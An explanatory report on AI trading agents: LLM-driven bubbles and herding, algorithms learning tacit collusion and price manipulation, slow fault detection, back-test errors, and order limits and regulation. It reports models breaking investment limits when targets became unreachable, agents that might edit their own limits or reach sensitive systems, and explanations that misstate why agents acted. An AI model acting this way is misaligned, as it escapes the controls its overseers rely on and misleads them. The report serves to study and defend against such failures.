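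In markets where all six agents were copies of the same model, the price stayed at or very near 60 with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the other 12 models formed bubbles, most of which peaked at more than ten times the fair value. In the original experiment, human traders formed bubbles in five of six markets.

The researchers then put six different models in one market, only two of which had formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. The mixed market produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm rounds. A bank that tested a model only alongside copies of that model could wrongly conclude that it would keep prices stable.

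Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest example of a sensible agent making a market worse. One copy traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. Gemini began by forecasting 60. But if the other five agents forecast 500 and Gemini forecasts 60, the price will be about 410 and Gemini's forecast will earn nothing. Gemini identified the others' trend-following and began doing the same. It earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles grew and burst faster than in a market of six Qwen agents.

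When GPT-5 Mini replaced Gemini, it also abandoned its forecast of 60, but it was more cautious. It earned only 320 points a round, and the bubbles formed more slowly. Choosing between the two on earnings alone would therefore favor Gemini, which made the market less stable.

Gemini had an advantage because it had information about the experiment that wasn't in its instructions, including the price formula. Saxena and colleagues also tested only one combination of six different models, so the 50% bubble rate applies to that combination and not to mixed markets in general.

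### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the information the agents received. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate clue, which made the traders' decisions somewhat independent, while Ross and colleagues removed most of that independence by giving every agent the same false comments. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because they serve clients with different needs but many read the same news and run on models from the same few suppliers.

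Giving agents separate information can also lead them to act alike. In the ECB experiment, slightly different private estimates helped the LLM agents settle on the same rule, while identical information left them divided. Each copy could use its own estimate to guess roughly what the others had seen.

Whether agents herd also depends on what they are rewarded for. Hansen and Lee's traders earned money according to the asset's final value, so copying a mistaken crowd would lose them money. Saxena and colleagues instead paid agents for predicting the next price, which made it profitable to agree with a mistaken crowd. A fund manager whose clients compare results every quarter has some of the same incentive to follow the crowd, even if the fund's stated aim is long-term growth.

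A market's prices can limit the damage. When agents sell a share, its price normally falls, which makes it a better bargain for anyone who still knows what it is worth. This couldn't happen in the ECB's fund, because an investor could always withdraw exactly 1, however many others had already left. In Saxena and colleagues' market, the price had the opposite effect, because higher forecasts raised it and so made the forecasts seem correct. In Hansen and Lee's market, the price adjusted slowly, which also gave traders a good reason to follow the crowd, though the LLMs mostly didn't act on it.

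Most of these simulations leave out some features of real markets, such as a broker's power to force a borrower to sell even when the borrower's agent would have held on. Correlated behaviour is also hard to identify after the event. Ross and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash as a case of algorithms acting alike, but the trading records fit better with one very large sale in a weak market.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine a theoretical model with 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 US institutions reported between 2013 and 2024 to estimate the systemic risk from AI. In their model, AI predictions move prices, which then influence later predictions. If each round of this feedback is r times as large as the one before, the total effect is 1/(1 − r) times the original shock. They estimate r at 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to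 54% larger.

The weak point in Meng and Chen's study is its measure of AI use. The institutions' filings list their holdings but not how they chose them, so Meng and Chen estimate AI adoption from how similar the holdings became. Holdings can also converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds. The 18% to 54% figure therefore depends on their model being right.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, called *Project Logos*. They will compare LLM agents with rule-based programs as portfolio managers under the same controlled conditions, and look for what makes their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026.

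## Simulated markets: collusion and manipulation learned by algorithms

The AI traders that believed false comments or joined bubbles did damage by making the same mistakes at the same time. Trading programs can also harm other investors by learning to compete less. Economists call it tacit collusion when traders keep their profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. The main experiments on tacit collusion in financial markets used programs that learn by trial and reward, not LLMs.

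### Why restraint can pay

Suppose traders A and B both know that a contract priced at $100 will pay $112 when it expires tonight. Each 1,000 contracts they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4,000, the price reaches $108 and each earns $4 on 4,000 contracts, or $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $106 and each earns $18,000.

| | B buys 3,000 | B buys 4,000 |
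|---|---|---|
| **A buys 3,000** | A $18,000, B $18,000 | A $15,000, B $20,000 |
| **A buys 4,000** | A $20,000, B $15,000 | A $16,000, B $16,000 |

If they trade only once, each earns more by buying 4,000, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy 4,000, and each earns $2,000 less than if both had held back.

Now suppose a similar contract trades every day, and whenever the price passes $106, both traders buy 4,000 on each of the next two days. A trader who stops holding back earns $20,000 that day and $16,000 on each of the next two, or $52,000 in all. If both hold back on all three days, each earns $54,000. Holding back is now the better choice, provided the traders care enough about later profits and can tell from the price whether someone bought more. Economists call the two days of heavy buying a punishment, though a program can follow the pattern without knowing that another trader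 exists.

### How programs learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market with a similar structure. Each round, traders buy and sell a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. In the main experiments, two informed traders know what the asset will pay, while noise traders place random orders. A third group buys when the price is below its long-run average and sells when it is above, without trying to work out what the asset is worth today. This group represents investors such as pension funds hedging a risk or small investors who trade on price patterns. A market maker sets the price, seeing only the total of the informed and random orders.

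Each informed trader is a Q-learning program, the type that withdrew too readily from a sound fund in the European Central Bank's experiment. It sees the value of the current asset, the value of the previous one and the previous price. It chooses among 15 order sizes, and its reward is its trading profit. It keeps a separate score for every order size in every situation, and its updating rule has one more term than in that experiment:

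new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The last term makes the value of an order depend on the situation it leads to, so a program can learn that a large order now tends to reduce its profit in the next round.

When there was little noise and the third group was large, the programs learned something close to the punishment pattern. Early in training, they choose orders at random, and large orders earn high scores. Once both programs regularly place large orders, the price moves close to the asset's true value and those scores fall. When the programs occasionally try other orders, small ones earn more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders also keep the next price move moderate, so the situation repeats. After a big price move, large orders still have the best score, so the programs place them, which produces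 the punishment.

Dou and colleagues checked this by introducing unexpected random orders after the programs had finished training. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led both programs to place larger orders in the next round, by similar amounts, and slightly larger ones in the round after. Neither program had deviated from its usual strategy beforehand, so they were reacting to the price alone. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

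With heavy noise, the price reveals little about the other program's order, so the punishment pattern can't form. The programs still ended up colluding through a version of the hot stove effect. If noise traders happen to buy when a program buys, the price jumps and a large order loses so much that the program seldom tries one again. If noise traders happen to sell instead, a large order earns an unusually high profit, and the program repeats it until its score for large orders falls to a realistic level. Only scores that are too low persist, so both programs settle on small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the punishment pattern "artificial intelligence".

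| | Little noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps orders small | Large price moves lead to a burst of larger orders | Both programs underrate large orders |
| Researchers force one program to place a larger order | It gains, then both trade heavily and earn less | It gains, then returns to small orders; the other never reacts |
| Effect of giving future profits less weight | Less collusion | Almost none |
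| Average profit of each program | About 54 | About 54 |
| Who lost the money | The third group, about 108 | The third group, 88; noise traders, 20 |

When the third group was small, only the learning bias produced collusion, however little noise there was. In that case, the market maker focuses on setting an accurate price, so informed traders have to limit their trading to avoid giving away what they know, and their orders become hard to infer from the price.

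Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. The programs scored about 0.75 in the low-noise market, but their profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. Even a perfect cartel of two earns just 12.5% more than two competitors, as in the payoff table. Most of the third group's loss would have occurred without collusion, since competing programs would have earned about 49 each.

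If A and B went three-quarters of the way to a cartel, they would buy 7,000 contracts between them, and the price would stop at $107. That is $5 short of the true value instead of $4, so the pricing error would grow by 25%, while profit would rise by only 9%. In the simulations, more collusion also meant less liquidity.

### Market makers that stop undercutting each other

*Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) studies two market-making programs that use Q-learning to set prices. Each offers to sell a client one share, which turns out to be worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. The client buys at the lower price if the share is worth at least that much to them. Clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth 4, so the programs face adverse selection and would have to charge 2.68 to break even. In theory, two market makers are enough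 to bring the price down to about that level, because each can take all the business by charging slightly less than the other.

The programs served a million clients in each of 1,000 runs and ended with an average price of 4.97. At a price of 5, each earned 0.30 per client on average. Either could have earned 0.59 by charging 4.90, but they didn't learn this.

This happens because profits vary so much from client to client. At a price of 4.90, a program earns 4.90, 0.90 or nothing from each client, with a standard deviation of 1.71. It tries each price at random only about 90 times, and an average of 90 results is typically off by about 0.18, more than half of the 0.29 it could gain. The other program's price is also changing in the meantime. As the random trials become rarer, prices stop falling.

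These programs have no memory of past prices, so they cannot learn to punish a rival. The cause is closer to the learning bias in Dou and colleagues' noisy market, because in both cases bad luck makes a more profitable choice look worse than it is. But Dou and colleagues' programs place orders that are too small, while these charge too much for taking the other side of an order, which an ordinary investor would see as a wider spread. They also raise their prices when their costs rise but leave them unchanged when costs fall.

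In a test by Colliard and colleagues, neither of two competing firms had a reason to fix a program that missed profits. Each firm could choose how long its program would experiment. A firm that chose more experimenting earned more for a while, but then the rival's program cut its price too and both firms were worse off.

### What planning adds

The programs described so far learn which orders have been profitable. Planning programs also anticipate how an order will change later prices and other investors' behaviour, so they can learn to profit from a whole sequence of trades. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, puts such programs in a market with "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

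Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $104. Two planning programs buy at an average of $103, and their buying pushes the price to $106. Feedback investors see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to $110. The programs then sell to them at an average of $107 while the price falls back to $104. The programs make $4 a share, and a feedback investor who bought at $108 loses $4. The same method works in reverse after bad news.

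Dou gives two reasons why collusion to create a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each trader has an incentive to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a trader who didn't take part. In the simulations, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, a more elaborate form of the punishment pattern. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and profited from them.

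In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) says this study, which he worked on with Dou and Ji, is still in progress. He reports that programs without planning did not produce the same price swings. He considers manipulation the greater worry for regulators because it makes prices unstable as well as less accurate. Manipulation could also harm some LLM agents, since those that Ouyang and Sui tested tended to expect recent price rises to continue.

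### Would this happen in a real market?

Dou and colleagues trained the programs in each simulation until none had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. During US trading hours, that many rounds would take between three and 8,500 years at one round per second, or between one day and eight and a half years at one round per millisecond.

They reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them, so the programs can learn without waiting for real trades. This answers the objection about time, but the two programs in the experiments learned alongside each other. A real firm would train its program against simulated rivals, and the habits it learned might not persist when it traded against a program that another firm had trained separately.

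The simulated markets were also small and stable. Collusion generally weakened as the number of informed traders rose from two to nine, and the pattern of news and noise never changed during training. In a real market, a new firm could enter and place the large orders that the others had learned to avoid. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, used a more advanced learning method in a market calibrated to produce realistic returns. Their traders behaved broadly like perfectly informed, rational ones, but the size of the effects sometimes differed, so learning biases could still arise in more realistic settings.

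Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms are more credible than those with people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market. Algorithms, he writes, "do not know the difference between the two". That is fair for Q-learning programs, but the newest LLMs often recognise a test. The more serious doubt, which his argument doesn't resolve, is whether the simulated market resembles a real one.

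Direct evidence from real markets is scarce because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The available evidence is indirect:

- Colliard and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brogaard and Garriott of high-frequency market makers in Canadian shares. The benefits of extra competitors continued beyond the second, as in the simulations and contrary to standard theory. Other explanations are possible.
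- Dou and colleagues cite research by Chen, Peng and Zhou which found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from small investors who trade on price patterns. This matches who lost in the simulations, but such strategies could make the same profits while competing.
- Outside finance, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites work by Musolff on price wars and tacit collusion among online sellers. Sellers can see each other's prices, whereas informed traders have to infer each other's orders.

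Collusion among learning programs is therefore a demonstrated possibility in simulated markets, and nobody has shown that it has cost real investors money.

### The problem of proving intent

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. They define collusion by behaviour, as a situation in which traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that earlier researchers might not apply the word to the learning bias. The word matters a great deal in court, though it does not change how much the investors on the other side lose.

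US competition law covers financial markets, and its enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent. This works for people because they find it hard to keep up collusion without talking. But if two firms each tell a program to maximise its own profit, enforcers may find no such communication, and the program's code would be of little help. In Dou and colleagues' experiment, a trained program consists of simple updating rules and a table of 46,500 scores, with no instruction to punish anyone.

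Like the researchers, an investigator with a copy of the program could feed it an unusual price and see whether its orders grow. This test might reveal learned punishment, but it would not prove that anyone at the firm intended the punishment. It would not detect the learning bias, because programs with that bias don't react to the unusual price. Each firm could even earn more, at least for a while, by correcting its own biased program, whereas a conspirator would be expected to lose by doing so.

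Manipulation by planning programs raises a similar difficulty. Almost none of Navinder Sarao's orders traded, which was evidence of spoofing. The planning programs, however, actually buy and sell, without giving anyone false information.

The algorithmic cases that reach court may be easier to investigate. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) cites the US Justice Department's lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. When many competitors use one company's product, an investigator can at least examine that link between them, which Dou and colleagues' traders lack.

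Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent. A rule based on results would not need such evidence, but it would require an estimate of what profits would have been under competition, which is easy to get in a simulation and very hard to get in a real market. Small orders are also weak evidence, since honest investors split up large orders too. Regulators could restrict the programs' design, but Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory could prevent learned punishment while making the learning bias worse.

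## Why a failing system is often noticed late

Investigators rarely test a trading program for learned collusion, or any other fault, until something makes them suspicious. The first sign is often disappointing profit. But profit in any one year can be good or bad whether or not the system is sound, so it takes a long time to identify a broken system from profit alone.

### How long a record has to be

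The usual measure of a strategy's performance is the Sharpe ratio, its return above cash divided by its volatility. Suppose a fund earns 9% a year while cash earns 4%, and its returns typically vary by 10 percentage points from year to year. Its Sharpe ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. Even when it is working properly, the fund does worse than cash in about three years out of ten.

To judge whether a record could be luck, statisticians calculate a t-statistic, which is roughly:

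t = annual Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

A strategy's t-statistic is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years it has traded. A common minimum for taking a result seriously is a t-statistic of 2, which a strategy with no skill has only about a 2% chance of reaching. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years to reach 2, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. One with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and by then the firm has probably replaced the software.

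### How long a change takes to show

A firm that knows how well its system used to perform has an easier task, because it only has to notice a change. Suppose a strategy with 10% volatility suddenly drops from a Sharpe ratio of +1 to −1, so it goes from beating cash by 10% a year to trailing it by 10%. The firm checks returns daily and accepts one false alarm every ten years, or 2,520 trading days.

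A standard formula for the average delay divides the logarithm of the time between false alarms by the information that each day's return provides:

delay ≈ ln(2,520) / [(2/√252)² / 2] ≈ 990 trading days

The first 2 is the fall in the ratio, and √252 converts it from a yearly figure to a daily one. The formula gives nearly four years, but it is accurate only when false alarms are much rarer than one a decade. A direct calculation for one a decade gives about 280 trading days, or 13 months, if the account was at its highest point when the fault began. In that time the strategy loses about 11% relative to cash, when it should have gained 11%.

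In this example, the best test is for the firm to track the account's drawdown, measured relative to cash, and investigate when it reaches about 15%. A sound strategy falls that far about once a decade through bad luck. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

Larger faults show up faster:

| Change in Sharpe ratio | Average delay, with a test designed for that change |
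|---|---|
| +1 to 0 | 610 trading days (2.4 years) |
| +1 to −1 | 280 trading days (13 months) |
| +1 to −3 | 110 trading days (5 months) |
| +1 to −7 | 38 trading days (under 2 months) |

These figures assume that each day's return is independent and follows a bell curve with constant volatility, that the firm knows the size of the change in advance, and that the fault appears all at once. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, and volatile days cluster, so the same threshold would probably cause more false alarms. A fault that develops gradually also takes longer to detect.

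Checking profit every minute instead of every day would barely help to reveal a failing system sooner. Over a shorter interval, the expected return shrinks faster than the random movement around it, so a year of minute-by-minute returns contains little more information about the average return than a year of daily returns.

### Why back-tests mislead

Firms can avoid waiting years for a live record by running a strategy on past data, which is called a back-test. Back-tests can mislead when a firm chooses the best of many attempts. If it tries 100 unrelated strategies with no skill on one year of data, there is a 90% chance that at least one will reach a t of 2, and the best will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. The article *Backtesting* explains that the threshold for t should therefore rise with the number of tests. For 100 tests, a simple correction raises it to about 3.5. *The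 Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) offers a correction that also allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Such corrections work only if the firm has kept an honest count of its failed attempts.

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd write in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* that another common error is to confuse a test result with the probability that a strategy works. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 strategies on five years of data, and only 50 of them work, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5. About nine of those 50 will reach a t-statistic of 2, but so will about 22 of the 950 useless ones. Fewer than a third of the strategies that pass the test will therefore be good ones, and most of the 50 good ones will fail it.

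The choice of shares can also inflate a result. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that an equal investment in each of 56 of today's largest US companies gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17.2%. An investor in January 2020 could not have known which companies would be on today's list. Only 48 of the 80 trading studies that Xia and colleagues reviewed reported how they handled this problem.

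Small timing errors in a test can make a losing strategy look profitable. Wang tested a rule that bought a share for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, the rule made 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test traded on them at prices from before the news. The rule lost 0.067% per trade when Wang used the exact publication times and traded at the next opening price.

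Automatic checks can miss such leaks. Wang planted leaks in recorded tests and ran a check that examined three fixed dates in each period, although the agents traded only every fifth day. In the 2026 data, none of the three dates was a decision day, and the check missed every leak that lasted a single day. After Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) measured how much an LLM benefits from having trained on text about the test period. GPT-5.6 Luna received only a company's ticker symbol and some dates, and had to guess how the company's shares would react to an earnings report. It was right 59.2% of the time for reports that came out before its training data ended and 53.3% of the time for later ones.

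### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

FinMem's designers reported that the LLM agent, which stores memories of past events, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.679 from trading Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. The period was only about half a year, so the t-statistic was about 1.9. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ratio over the same dates was 0.927 with one version of GPT-4o and 0.404 with another. In a broader test using two decades of data on 91 randomly selected shares, FinMem's ratio averaged −0.253, compared with 0.315 for buying and holding the shares.

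Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, compared five published agents in two half-years when the market rose by similar amounts. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the half-year after the underlying model's training data ended. Two half-years are weak evidence, especially from researchers who were proposing a rival method. In their more convincing memory test, GPT-4o and two other models scored 85% to 93% on questions about past prices and market moves. *MemTrial* (2026) found a similar pattern when LLMs divided money among types of investment. Five of six did worse than an equal split after their training data ended, though only by 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points a month.

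*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLMs that traded Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. Company names were hidden, which reduces the effect of the models' memory. Five models beat the market index, which rose by 37%. The researchers separated each model's returns into the parts that came from the general market, from favouring certain types of share, and from picking individual shares. Share-picking lost money for nine of the ten models and gained almost nothing for the other. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest total return, but its share-picking reduced that return by about 15 percentage points.

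Wang's 2026 benchmark covers 91 runs by six small and mid-size models in a rising market, a falling one and a crash. No run showed a statistically significant return from skill. That is weak evidence about any one run, because a run would have needed a skill return of about 14% a year to be distinguishable from chance. The average skill return over all the runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a likely range of −4.7% to 0.1%. A simple trend-following rule earned 19% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. Stronger models might do better, but a firm would need evidence of that from trading after their training data ended.

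### Signals that respond faster than profit

Comparing a system with something similar removes much of the noise that hides a fault. Suppose a fault costs a portfolio 2% a year, and the portfolio's annual returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The fault lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.13, and detecting it at a t-statistic of 2 would take 225 years. If the gap between the portfolio's return and a simple benchmark's has a standard deviation of 3 points, detection would take nine years. If the firm also runs the previous version of the software on the same data, without real money, the standard deviation of the gap between the two versions might be half a point, and detection would take three months.

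In 2020 GPT-5.6 Luna gained an average of 0.9% in runs with company names hidden. An owner who looked only at the account balance would have seen no cause for alarm, but the S&P 500 fund gained 17.2% that year. A benchmark also has to carry risk similar to that of the system's portfolio. In 2022 all six of Wang's models lost less than the fund, largely because they held so much cash.

Other signals don't depend on profit. Suppose a program normally sends about 1,000 orders a day, with a typical variation of 50. If a fault raises the number of orders to 1,500, the change is ten times the usual variation, and the firm can see it the same day.

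| Signal | Example of a warning | How soon it can appear | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | A 15% drawdown | Months or years | Small or gradual faults |
| Inputs | A risk figure falls to a hundredth of its usual size | Minutes | False data that looks normal |
| Position limits | The system tries to exceed a limit much more often than usual | Minutes to days | Bad decisions within the limits |
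| Order patterns | The number of orders jumps by half | Minutes to a day | Bad decisions at the usual pace |
| Simple benchmark | The system trails a portfolio of similar risk | Months or years | Faults that affect both |
| Previous version | An update changes many decisions without explanation | Before launch | Faults in both versions |

The faster signals can also have harmless causes. A busy news day raises the number of orders, and a good update is supposed to change some decisions. LLMs can also answer the same request differently each time. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model with different random settings ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. Before a firm compares a new version with the old one, it needs to measure how often the old one gives different answers to the same request. If that happens in 3% of cases and the new version differs from the old one in 12%,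 the firm should find out why.

### Do an agent's plans change before a large loss?

An agent's written plans might give an earlier warning. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) tested this idea with TradeArena, a simulator that records an agent's plans, its orders and any changes that risk limits force on them. The agents made weekly decisions about the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum. Xue converted each plan into a list of numbers, so that similar plans had similar numbers, and examined the four weeks before each low point in the account's value.

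Xue reports that the plans moved away from their usual content and became less varied. With one method of converting the text, variety fell in 78 of 80 windows from eight runs. In the runs with risk limits, a simple classifier was 76% to 81% accurate at telling the weeks before the deepest low from ordinary weeks.

The evidence is much weaker than these percentages suggest. Xue chose the windows with hindsight, and each one leads up to the bottom of a fall, not its start. By then the agent may already have read about falling prices and its own losses, so its plans may be a response to the trouble instead of an early sign of it. Ten four-week windows also add up to 40 weeks of a 52-week run, so either most of the run counts as the approach to a failure, or the windows overlap and some weeks count more than once.

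The measure of variety is also unclear. Xue calls it "effective rank" but gives no formula. In one test it falls by about 280 for a set of 52 plans, though under the usual definition it could never be higher than 52. When Xue asked three models to state only their intended holdings, without explanations, the narrowing was clear for GPT-5.5, slight for Claude Opus 4.7 and absent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

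Xue also did not test the signal on new runs as they happened, which would show how many false alarms it causes. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and four weeks in a year come before a serious low. It would warn in about three of those four weeks, but it would also give false alarms in about ten of the other 48. The signal is worth testing properly, but a firm should not rely on it yet.

A firm can also count how often its risk limits cut back an agent's attempted trades, which is simpler than analysing the agent's language. In a TradeArena experiment with 51 US shares, GPT-5.5 at one point tried to put 160% of the account into two classes of shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. The prices of the two classes move almost identically. The risk limits cut the combined holding to less than 10%.

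### Why people miss or hide the warnings

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one system can overwhelm staff who watch hundreds. If a firm has 500 strategies and each causes one false alarm every ten years, staff receive about 50 false alarms a year. If two real failures also trigger alarms each year, 25 of every 26 alarms are false. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong start to check less carefully. Messages not designed as alerts, like the e-mails that Knight's staff left unread, are even easier to ignore.

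Because returns are noisy, a client can't easily disprove an excuse such as "difficult markets". The people who understand a model best may also have the most to lose from admitting a fault. AXA Rosenberg's managers hid an error they knew about, and a Two Sigma researcher allegedly altered models that affected his pay.

LLM agents create more material than people can read. If an agent makes 200 decisions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, checking them all takes almost seven hours. If the reviewer checks only ten a day and one decision in 1,000 is faulty, finding the first fault will take about 100 working days on average.

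An agent's explanation may seem sensible to a reviewer but not reveal why the agent acted. In Wang's tests, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. But they sold 31.4% of the shares they held after a bad headline and 31.2% when Wang hid the headlines from them, so they were probably responding to the fall in price. In the Chinese test, one model justified buying a share by its "low valuation, high safety margin", though Zhu and colleagues had given it no information about valuations.

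Firms might use other AI models to review trading records. Xue tested five models on this task, having them look for problems such as rejected orders and unsupported claims. They scored 76% to 88% on standard tasks and 74% to 80% on tasks designed to tempt them into false conclusions, and each had at least six outright failures. False warnings can also do harm when an agent acts on them. When Xue gave three trading agents a false report of serious risk problems, all three reduced their intended positions. Two of them ended the simulated year almost 9 percentage points worse off than in runs with accurate reports, though part of that gap could be chance because it compares single runs.

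## Limits on orders, accounts and whole markets

A hard limit can stop a failing system before anyone knows what is wrong with it, because the check only compares an order or a balance with a fixed number. But each limit catches only problems that affect the number it checks, so firms need several.

### Caps inside a firm

Suppose a firm lets a trading agent hold up to $100,000 of shares, caps each order at $10,000, and allows 20 orders a minute. If the agent goes wrong and buys as fast as it can, the limits on order size and rate alone would let it spend $200,000 a minute. The $100,000 limit on holdings stops it after ten orders, or 30 seconds.

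| Limit | Example | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $10,000 an order | A wrong unit or an extra zero | Many small orders |
| Price | No more than 3% from the last trade | Buying up a thin order book | A price that moves a little with each order |
| Message rate | 20 orders a minute | A program stuck in a loop | A few large orders |
| Position | $100,000 in total | A growing unwanted holding | Repeated buying and selling, which pays the spread each time |
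| Daily loss | Stop after losing 3% | A sudden failure | Small losses every day |

The position check has to count waiting orders as well as shares already bought. If the agent holds $80,000 of shares and has $15,000 of purchases waiting, another $10,000 order could take it over its limit, to $105,000, so the software should reject it. A check that counted only completed trades would calculate $90,000 and allow the order. The software also needs a rule for missing prices, which caused Citigroup's warning about its whole basket to fail. A safer design rejects any order it can't value.

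A daily loss limit works well against sudden failures. With $100,000 in the account and a 3% limit, the firm loses about $3,000, or somewhat more if prices jump past the limit or the firm has to sell into a thin market. But an agent that loses 0.1% a day never comes near the limit. After 252 trading days, about a year, the account has lost about 22% of its starting value (1 − 0.999²⁵²), or $22,300.

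Lowering the daily limit to 0.1% wouldn't solve this. An account with an annual volatility of 10% and a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses at least that much on about two days in five, even when its strategy is sound. A limit on the drawdown works better. A 15% limit would stop the losing agent on day 163, and the sound account would reach it through bad luck about once a decade. A 5% limit would stop the agent on day 52 but interrupt the sound strategy far more often.

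### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

Writing a limit into an LLM agent's instructions is not enough to make the agent obey it. In tests by Ling and colleagues, all eight models broke an investment limit once they could no longer reach their target within it.

A firm can instead put ordinary code between the agent and the broker. The agent proposes an order, and the code checks the share, quantity and price against the limits. Only this code has the password needed to send the order. A false story or a planted instruction may change what the agent proposes, but it doesn't change the code's checks. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June use the term "execution boundaries" for such controls. The consortium's members come from finance, technology and universities, and their views are not Bank policy. They thought the techniques for building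 these controls were increasingly well established.

An agent also has to be kept separate from the computers that enforce its limits, because if it can edit files there, it might raise its own limit to finish a task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* notes that agents without strict access controls have got into sensitive systems even while pursuing legitimate aims.

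Releasing a new version in stages limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Suppose the new version would lose $1 million in its first hour if it handled all of a firm's money. If it starts with 1% of the money, it loses about $10,000 and the firm can withdraw it. A two-week trial is much less useful against slow faults, because a loss of 0.1% a day adds up to only about 1% over ten trading days, which is well within the normal movement of an account with 10% annual volatility.

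A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and blocks new ones, but it can't undo completed trades. Someone at the firm still has to decide whether to sell an unwanted position at once, probably at a poor price, or wait and risk a larger loss. The switch can also create an unwanted position. Suppose an agent is buying $50,000 of one oil company's shares and selling $50,000 of another's, to profit from the gap between their prices. If the switch stops it after the purchase but before the sale, the firm is left with an unintended $50,000 bet on oil shares.

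Stopping a system can also cut off a service that people need. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could also delay payments across the financial system. A bank therefore needs another way to make payments before it can safely use the switch.

### What US and European rules require

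In the United States, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) makes brokers responsible for most of these limits. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and Knight later paid a penalty for breaking it. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system and brokers that let customers trade through their connection.

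The text of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, judged one by one or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates
- admit only people and accounts that the broker has approved
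- give the broker's surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The financial limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund can't run them on the broker's behalf, however good its software is. This resembles separating an LLM agent from the code that checks its orders, because in both cases the party placing the orders doesn't control the limits.

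The rule gives no figures and doesn't mention a kill switch. Each broker has to choose its own thresholds and be able to defend them as appropriate. That makes sense, since a limit that suits a small retail broker would stop a large bank from working. But it also means a firm can have every required control and still set one too loosely, as Citigroup did in London under different rules.

The EU's rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm are more specific. The main ones are in a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU. Firms must check every order against limits on its price, value and volume, and must limit the number of messages they send. They must also have a throttle, which guards directly against a loop like Knight's. It counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and, after a set number of repetitions, switches the system off until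 a designated member of staff turns it back on.

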